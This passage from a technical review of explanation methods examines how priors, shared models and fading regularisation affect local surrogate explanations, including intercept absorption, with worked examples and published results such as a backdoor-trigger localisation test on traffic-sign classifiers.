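The backdoor experiment is more direct because the trigger's location is known. It used 500 images for each of two infected traffic-sign classifiers. The score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the real trigger, divided by their combined area.

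| Method | BadNet classifier | TrojanAttack classifier |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse (the prior) | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

For BadNet, the reconstructed trigger was close to the real one but did not overlap it. The prior still improved the result slightly because it also raised the importance of nearby pixels. An imprecise prior can therefore be useful, although the gains over LIME were small in both cases.

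Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is one more piece of evidence and that it is unwise to discard evidence without a reason. This is a fair defence of priors from reliable sources. However, the consistency results are weak evidence of accuracy, since a strong wrong prior would also produce nearly identical explanations in every run.

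### BayLIME and the intercept

BayLIME is designed to make explanations more consistent, more robust to the neighbourhood setting and better at identifying important features. It is not designed to correct the intercept, and its regression formula has no separate intercept. An informative prior can still reduce absorption, because when the data are weak it shrinks the coefficients towards μ₀ instead of zero, but none of the experiments tests this.

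The software may treat the intercept differently from the formula. According to the BayLIME code page, its informative settings use a modified version of scikit-learn's Bayesian regression. The unmodified version, *sklearn.linear_model.BayesianRidge*, fits an intercept by default and does not treat it as a probabilistic parameter, according to its documentation. If the modified version keeps this behaviour, the prior applies only to the feature coefficients, as in the one-feature formula above.

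Users also need to check which prior their software uses. BayLIME's default setting is ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. The image-explanation package visualime has a separate implementation with two options that are described as equivalent to BayLIME's informative settings, but these options fix only the precisions and have no setting for the prior mean. They can change the strength of shrinkage, but they still shrink coefficients towards zero.

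### A prior learned from the whole dataset

The main variant of TICL³, the system whose regional variant often gave empty explanations, gets its prior from the data. Eisenberg and colleagues do not call it a prior, but it is mathematically equivalent to one. The method has four steps.

1. Run the tabular foundation model on the training rows, hiding each row's own label, to get class probabilities and internal representations.
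2. Fit one linear model with coefficients P to all these probabilities.
3. For a new input, find the 400 training rows with the most similar representations and fit a second linear model, with coefficients D, to the errors the shared model makes on those rows. Closer rows get more weight.
4. Use P + D as the coefficients for the new input, with the two intercepts added together.

The penalty in step 3 applies to D, the difference between the final coefficients W = P + D and the shared coefficients P. When the neighbours carry little information, the penalty therefore keeps W close to P.

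For a feature uncorrelated with the others, the published settings give

D = (|Szr| − 0.0025) / (Szz + 0.0075), with the sign of Szr,

and D = 0 if |Szr| is 0.0025 or less. Szr measures how the feature varies together with the shared model's errors among the neighbours. It equals Szz multiplied by the difference between the true local slope and the shared one.

The next table gives the results of this formula for a feature with a shared slope of 0.05, or 5 percentage points of probability per unit. It compares the main variant with a local model that has the same penalty but no shared part.

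| Feature's standard deviation among neighbours | True slope 0.05: local only | True slope 0.05: shared + local | True slope 0: local only | True slope 0: shared + local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

The prior prevents the flattening seen in the local model when the shared effect also holds locally, but leaves an effect that does not exist when the classifier is locally flat. In the last row, the shared model produces an explanation of 0.050 in both cases because the feature varies too little among the neighbours for the penalty to allow any correction.

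The local intercept has no penalty, so it can correct the average prediction even when D is zero. The surrogate then predicts well for the neighbours even though its coefficients are copied from the shared model. This is a milder version of intercept absorption, in which the intercept hides only the difference between local and shared effects.

### The ablation of the shared model

Eisenberg and colleagues compared the two parts separately and together on ten datasets, explaining 50 inputs from each. The SVM score in the table is how often a linear classifier, given only the features each explanation selects, assigns the same class as the predictor.

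| Model | Accuracy | Nonzero explanations | Deletion score | SVM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 90.18% | 68% | 0.52 | 70.7% |
| Shared only | 76.13% | 100% | 0.61 | 95.4% |
| Shared + local | 89.90% | 100% | 0.53 | 88.8% |

The shared model eliminated empty explanations but lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. The shared-only model also produced a nonzero explanation for every input, even though its coefficients are the same for every input in a dataset. A nonzero explanation is therefore not evidence that the system has found a local effect.

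The shared-only model also had the highest deletion and SVM scores, despite much lower accuracy. Each model explains its own predictions, and a single linear rule is easy to explain and reproduce. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore advise reading these scores together with accuracy.

The deletion scores of the local-only and combined models do not clearly differ (paired difference 0.027, 95% interval −0.078 to 0.114). But this comparison leaves out the about 160 inputs whose local-only explanations are empty, where the shared model makes the most difference.

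Whether an inherited explanation is faithful depends on what it is meant to explain. It correctly describes the last step of TICL³, which multiplies the features by these coefficients to compute class scores. It may still misrepresent how the complete system, including its choice of neighbours, responds when a feature changes. It may also misrepresent the foundation model, whose output could be flat around the input being explained. Finite differences at inputs whose local-only explanations are empty would show how many of the added effects are real.

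Using 30 neighbours instead of 400 raised accuracy by 1.29 percentage points but lowered the paired deletion score by 0.130 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.234). This would be consistent with smaller neighbourhoods giving better local intercepts but less reliable coefficients, though the experiment did not separate the two effects.

One synthetic task is a harder test for a shared prior because it has two groups of inputs whose labels depend on different pairs of features. On identifying the pair for the input's own group, TICL³ scored 0.548, while MAPLE, which fits local models without a shared model, scored 0.624. TICL³ scored higher than MAPLE on the other three tasks. LIME scored 0.964 on the two-group task when it explained the foundation model directly. A shared model blends the two groups' effects, which may have lowered TICL³'s score, but the comparison is not conclusive because the methods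 differ in other ways and all four features also help to identify the group.

### Priors on normalised attributions

A prior may also specify only the relative importance of the features. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prior in a system called xFedAlign. In federated learning, several organisations or devices (clients) train a common model without sharing their data. Clients' explanations for the same class can differ because their data differ, and xFedAlign tries to make these explanations more similar.

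Each client trains a small surrogate to reproduce the main model's class probabilities. It takes the absolute values of the surrogate's attributions and divides them by their sum to get each feature's share. The client then averages these shares for each class, keeps the largest, adds noise for privacy and sends them to a server. The server takes the median across clients for each feature, rescales the result and returns it as the shared prior. During training, each client penalises its surrogate for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the surrogate's shares and the prior. This divergence measures how much the two differ and is zero when they match.

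The normalisation discards the size and sign of every attribution. Suppose, for example, that a class contains only the input (0.5, 0.8) from the running example, with contributions counted from zero, and that the prior has the correct shares, 0.71 and 0.29.

| Surrogate | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Normalised shares | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0 |
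| Shrunken to a tenth | 0.020, 0.008 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0 |
| Sign of x₁ reversed | −0.20, 0.08 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0 |
| Misplaced | 0.116, 0.298 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.097 |
| Absorbed | 0, 0 | undefined | undefined |

Such a prior can correct misplaced effects, but it cannot restore their magnitude. Multiplying all the contributions by the same factor leaves the penalty unchanged, so the size of the coefficients has to come from matching the outputs. This works if the surrogate uses one intercept for many inputs, but not if it can choose a new intercept for each. Because the prior is an average for a whole class, individual explanations can also vary as long as their average stays the same.

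One remedy is to take the missing size from a fixed constant. In the running example, the output rises by 0.28 from the baseline (0, 0). Multiplying this total by the shares gives the correct contributions of 0.20 and 0.08. If some contributions are negative, their signs must also come from another source.

Wasif and colleagues varied the weight of the alignment penalty on MNIST. They measured drift as the average divergence between the clients' explanations and the shared prior.

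| Alignment weight | Drift (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0925 | 0.1715 | 0.9006 |
| 0.2 | 0.0841 | 0.1691 | 0.9001 |
| 0.4 | 0.0793 | 0.1690 | 0.8996 |

The strongest alignment reduced drift by 14%, while deletion and insertion scores changed by less than their variation between runs. Wasif and colleagues conclude that the prior improves consistency without reducing faithfulness. The results support this for feature rankings, but the prior did not make the rankings noticeably more faithful.

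Their view that the clients are consistent mainly because of alignment is less convincing. Removing the alignment penalty raised drift by about 0.008, whereas removing the privacy noise raised it by about 0.049. Training the surrogates for longer also increased drift, from 0.084 after one pass to 0.116 after four, as one would expect if fitting each client's own data more closely moves the surrogates away from a common prior.

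### Attribution priors that change the classifier

The term "attribution prior" usually refers to a method that retrains the classifier itself. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, minimise

prediction error + λ · Ω(Φ),

where Φ contains the classifier's own feature attributions and Ω is large when they lack some desired property. Ross and colleagues had introduced the idea earlier with a penalty on the gradients of features that a user had marked as unimportant. Erion and colleagues instead penalise relations between attributions, so that the user does not have to choose a target for each feature. One of their priors favours similar attributions for neighbouring pixels, another favours similar attributions for related genes, and a third concentrates the attributions on a few features.

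A user may believe that x₂ should not matter in the running example, where its true slope is 0.1. An attribution prior discourages the classifier from using x₂ during training. If this succeeds, a surrogate coefficient of zero becomes correct. A strong BayLIME prior centred on zero for x₂ also produces a coefficient near zero, but the explanation is wrong because the classifier still uses x₂.

Training with such a prior requires attributions at every step, which can be slow. Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation. Erion and colleagues use a variant called expected gradients, which averages

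(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

over reference inputs x′ from the training data, with the slope taken at a random point between x′ and x. One random reference per training example is enough, because errors average out over many steps. This adds only one gradient calculation per training step.

On CIFAR-10, the smoothness prior produced visibly smoother attribution maps and more than doubled the classifier's accuracy on very noisy images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 0.93 to 0.85. Erion and colleagues allowed a drop in accuracy of up to 10% when choosing the penalty's strength. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was still significant but modest.

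The smoothness prior is itself biased towards small effects. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions, so halving every attribution halves the penalty, and a classifier whose output never changes has no penalty. The prior that concentrates attributions on a few features does not have this bias, because it depends only on the attributions' relative sizes.

An attribution prior does not prevent intercept absorption in a surrogate fitted afterwards, because absorption can occur in a surrogate for any classifier. The prior does not necessarily help a weight-generating network either. Gradients of the network's complete output include changes in the intercept, so attributions based on them can satisfy the prior perfectly even when the coefficients shown to the user are all zero.

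## Regularisation that fades during training

A prior that keeps its full weight until the end of training affects the final explanation even where the prior is wrong. Fading regularisation lowers that weight towards zero during training, so that the prior guides the coefficients early on and the classifier's outputs determine their final values. This works only if the outputs contain enough information to determine the coefficients. No published study appears to have measured how a fading prior affects intercept absorption, so the case for using one rests mainly on calculation.

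### The loss and common schedules

At training step t, the surrogate minimises

(1/N) Σ (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))² + λ(t) · (1/N) Σ ‖w(xₙ) − m‖²,

where w(xₙ) contains the intercept and coefficients for input n, and m contains the values the prior favours. The weight λ(t) starts at λ₀ and falls on a schedule such as one of these:

| Schedule | Weight at step t | Total over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step | λ₀ until step T, then 0 | λ₀T |
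| Linear | λ₀(1 − t/T) until step T, then 0 | about λ₀T/2 |
| Exponential | λ₀e^(−t/T) | about λ₀T |
| Inverse | λ₀/(1 + t/T) | no upper limit |

The total regularisation matters wherever the outputs provide no information about the weights. Only the prior then moves the weights from their starting values, so a small total leaves them nearly unchanged.

### Matching a single output

In the running example, the surrogate has to output 0.88 at (0.5, 0.8). Write z = (1, 0.5, 0.8) for the numbers that multiply the intercept and the two coefficients. For a prior weight of λ, the best surrogate is

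b = m + z · (f(x) − Σ mⱼzⱼ) / (λ + ‖z‖²).

The table applies this to two priors that expect the same intercept but opposite rankings of the features.

| Prior weight | From prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | Output | From prior (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.552, 0.326, 0.142) | 0.828 | (0.531, 0.116, 0.325) | 0.849 |
| 0.1 | (0.575, 0.338, 0.160) | 0.872 | (0.545, 0.123, 0.336) | 0.875 |
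| Towards 0 | (0.579, 0.340, 0.163) | 0.880 | (0.548, 0.124, 0.338) | 0.880 |

Both surrogates end with a perfect match, but they rank the features differently. As λ goes to zero, each surrogate approaches the exact match nearest its own prior, and the two end up 99% as far apart as their priors were. The prior therefore still affects the result even as its weight goes to zero, and the first surrogate ranks the features correctly only because its prior did.

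The error changes the weights only in the direction of z, so nothing later undoes what the prior did in other directions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies how networks suppress features, derives the same split for gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. In its setting, the components that the loss constrains decay, while the rest stay unchanged.

Fading the regularisation helps even less if the prior does not constrain the intercept. As the previous section showed, the surrogate can then keep the prior's coefficients with zero error and zero penalty, so removing the penalty has no effect.

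### Neighbourhoods that determine the slope

The result is very different when samples around the input determine the coefficient. The next table shows the earlier weak-data example, with a true effect of 0.4, Szz = 0.25 and a free intercept, as the weight of its two priors decreases.

| Prior weight λ | Prior's share of the estimate | Coefficient, prior mean 0.3 | Coefficient, prior mean −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
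| 1 | 80% | 0.320 | −0.160 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.371 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.396 | 0.373 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The prior's influence disappears as its weight fades during training, so even a prior with the wrong sign does no lasting harm. The intercept also recovers, falling from 0.78 to the correct 0.5 with the wrong-sign prior.

Many real neighbourhoods lie between these extremes. When two features always rise and fall together, fading the regularisation removes the prior's effect on the sum of their coefficients, but the prior still affects how that sum is split between them.

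The earlier check of fitting twice with different prior means also works here if both runs use the same schedule. If the two runs end with different coefficients, the prior determined them or training stopped too soon.

### Networks with shared parameters

Neither result is guaranteed for a weight-generating network, because the same parameters produce the weights for every input. Suppose, for example, that the classifier is f(x) = 0.6 + 0.4x, and the network generates an intercept of a + cx and a coefficient of d. Its output is a + (c + d)x, so when a = 0.6, any c and d that add up to 0.4 match the classifier everywhere, but only d appears in the explanation as the feature's effect.

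If the prior pulls only d towards 0.3, c settles at 0.1 and d stays at 0.3 after the prior fades. If the penalty also pulls c towards zero with equal weight, the remaining 0.1 is split equally and d ends at 0.35. With the same penalty but a prior mean of −0.3, d ends at 0.05, and the varying intercept c absorbs most of the effect. More training inputs do not help, because they all depend on the same sum, c + d.

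The nearest-match rule for single inputs also fails here. A separate fit at x = 0.5, with a prior intercept of 0.6 and a prior slope of 0.3, would end at a slope of 0.32, not 0.35. In a large network, random batches and momentum can also move the weights from one exact match to another once the prior is gone. Hammer and colleagues warn that an unregularised network of this type can easily find degenerate solutions without strict local constraints.

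A penalty on local changes can supply the missing constraints if it remains after the prior fades. In the running example, both priors lead to (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) with the two neighbours used earlier.

### A leftover L1 penalty

Absorption can return as the prior fades if another penalty stays in place. Suppose the running example keeps an L1 penalty of 0.01 on all the weights while the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) fades, and the surrogate always matches the output exactly.

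| Prior weight | Intercept | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.338 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.320 | 0.162 |
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| 0.001 | 0.880 | 0 | 0 |

While the prior is strong, it keeps the coefficients away from zero. Once its weight falls below about 0.0025, a quarter of the L1 strength, the absorbed surrogate is the best solution again. A schedule that ends at zero must cross that threshold, although training may stop before the weights fully reach that solution.

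Fading both penalties at the same rate does not solve this, because the choice among exact matches depends only on the ratio of the penalties' weights. If the two weights are always equal, the surrogate ends up with the solution in the third row of the table, however small the weights become. The L1 penalty has to fade faster than the prior, or a penalty on local changes has to outweigh the L1 penalty.

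### Fading too early or too late

A prior that fades too early never moves the weights far from their starting values. The next table shows gradient descent on the running example, starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.01. The prior is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), its weight falls linearly from 1, and training continues until the match is exact.

| Steps until the prior's weight reaches zero | Intercept | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
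|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.466 | 0.233 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.244 | 0.351 |
| 100 | 0.538 | 0.301 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 0.579 | 0.340 | 0.163 |

With a fade of 10 steps, the surrogate is still close to the misplaced solution that gradient descent finds without a prior. In directions that the output does not constrain, training reduces the surrogate's distance from the prior to a fraction of about exp(−2 × step size × total prior weight) of its starting value. This fraction eventually reaches zero under the inverse schedule. Under the other schedules, the final weights still depend partly on the starting weights.

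Fading too late causes the opposite problem, because correcting the prior from the classifier's outputs takes time. In the weak-data example, once the prior has gone, gradient descent with the same step size takes about 920 steps to remove 99% of the coefficient's remaining error, even if the intercept is always at its best value. If Szz is only 0.00005, as in the most extreme fit in the section on shrinkage, this takes about 4.6 million steps. A training run of ordinary length would leave the coefficient near the prior, even though the data determine it in principle. The common practice of lowering the step size towards the end of training slows the correction further.

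### Related experiments

Eisenberg and colleagues cite ILLUME, by Piaggesi and colleagues, as their example of learned local surrogate models. ILLUME's sparsity constraint tightens during training instead of fading. Training starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, raises sparsity linearly to the chosen level, and then fine-tunes the sparse network. Piaggesi and colleagues do this to avoid "dead" hidden units, which stop contributing to the output. They use no fading prior and do not test for intercept absorption.

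*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) is a closer match. It describes a network that selects important features by scoring each one. A second network predicts the classifier's output from the highest-scoring features alone. An adversarial network is trained to make the same prediction from the discarded features, and the selector is trained to make that prediction fail.

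To give the selector a better start, Liang and colleagues blended its scores z with scores r from Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's slope by its value. In epoch m, the m-th pass through the training data, the blended score of feature j is proportional to

zⱼ^(m/(m+1)) · rⱼ^(1/(m+1)).

If the selector scores two features 0.8 and 0.2 and the prior scores them 0.2 and 0.8, the first feature's blended score is 0.50 in epoch 1 and 0.75 in epoch 9. The method also penalises differences between the selector's scores and the blended scores, with the penalty divided by m + 1. Liang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero in their ablation, so only the prior's influence on the blend faded there.

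The ablation used film reviews, with ten words selected from each. The table shows how often each prediction agreed with the classifier's prediction from the full text.

| Prediction | With the fading prior | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, selected words only (higher is better) | 98.48% | 98.38% |
| Classifier, remaining words only (lower is better) | 59.05% | 60.22% |
| New network trained on selected words (higher is better) | 98.70% | 98.97% |
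| New network trained on remaining words (lower is better) | 81.83% | 81.07% |

The prior slightly improved two measures and slightly worsened the other two. Liang and colleagues conclude that it sped up the start of training without improving the final scores. The selector did not reproduce the prior's weaknesses, since Gradient × Input alone scored only 87.31% on the first measure. Removing the adversarial network, by contrast, lowered the score on that measure to 78.31%.

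This resembles the case of a neighbourhood that determines its own slope, where the rest of the objective determines the solution and the prior affects only the path to it. But it is weak evidence about absorption, because the selector has no intercept, its scores always sum to one, and the tests depend on which words it selects rather than on the size of any effect.

Another option is to hold part of a model fixed at first and release it later. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) recommends this for networks that predict both a mean and a variance. Training the mean first, with the variance fixed, makes a bad local minimum less likely. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to fix the intercept at a baseline output, train the coefficients, and then release the intercept. In the running example, gradient descent from zero would then reach the wrongly ranked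 coefficients found earlier for an intercept fixed at 0.6. Releasing the intercept would not correct them, because the surrogate would already match the output.

### Fixed priors that lose influence as data accumulate

A fixed prior like BayLIME's also loses influence, but only where samples accumulate, whereas a fading schedule lowers the prior's weight everywhere, even where the data cannot replace it.

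That difference matters when the samples are few and noisy, because fading then removes the benefit of a good prior as well as the harm of a bad one. Suppose a feature with a true effect of 0.4 is on in 10 of 20 equally weighted samples, so that Szz is 5, and the outputs scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3. After a complete fade, the coefficient's typical error is 0.13 whatever the prior was. A fixed prior with λ = 5 reduces this error to 0.08 if its mean is 0.3 but raises it to 0.36 if its mean is −0.3.

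Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, let the amount of data set a prior's weight automatically. They fit a separate linear model for each new input, using the real outcomes of similar training examples. A more flexible model, the teacher, supplies a prior for the linear model's output at that input. The prior's weight is

μ / √n,

where μ is the prediction error of a single linear model for the whole dataset divided by the teacher's error, and n is the effective number of neighbours. The neighbours' weights always add up to 1. On a dataset of car fuel economy, μ was 2.03 and n ranged from 39 to 172, so the prior's weight ranged from about 0.33 down to 0.15.

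This prior applies to the output, not the coefficients, so the unpenalised intercept can satisfy it alone. Only the neighbours provide information about the feature effects. Craig and colleagues found that predictions were better with both the prior and the similarity weights than with either alone, but that comparison does not test whether the coefficients are the right size.

Their L1 penalty does not weaken as neighbours accumulate. They choose its strength once for the whole dataset, then give the most weight to training examples for which the teacher predicts a similar outcome. If the teacher's predictions are normally distributed, this weighting cuts their variance to a third. For a single feature with a linear effect, and ignoring the teacher's prior, the penalty then subtracts three times as much from the local coefficient as from the coefficient of a model for the whole dataset.
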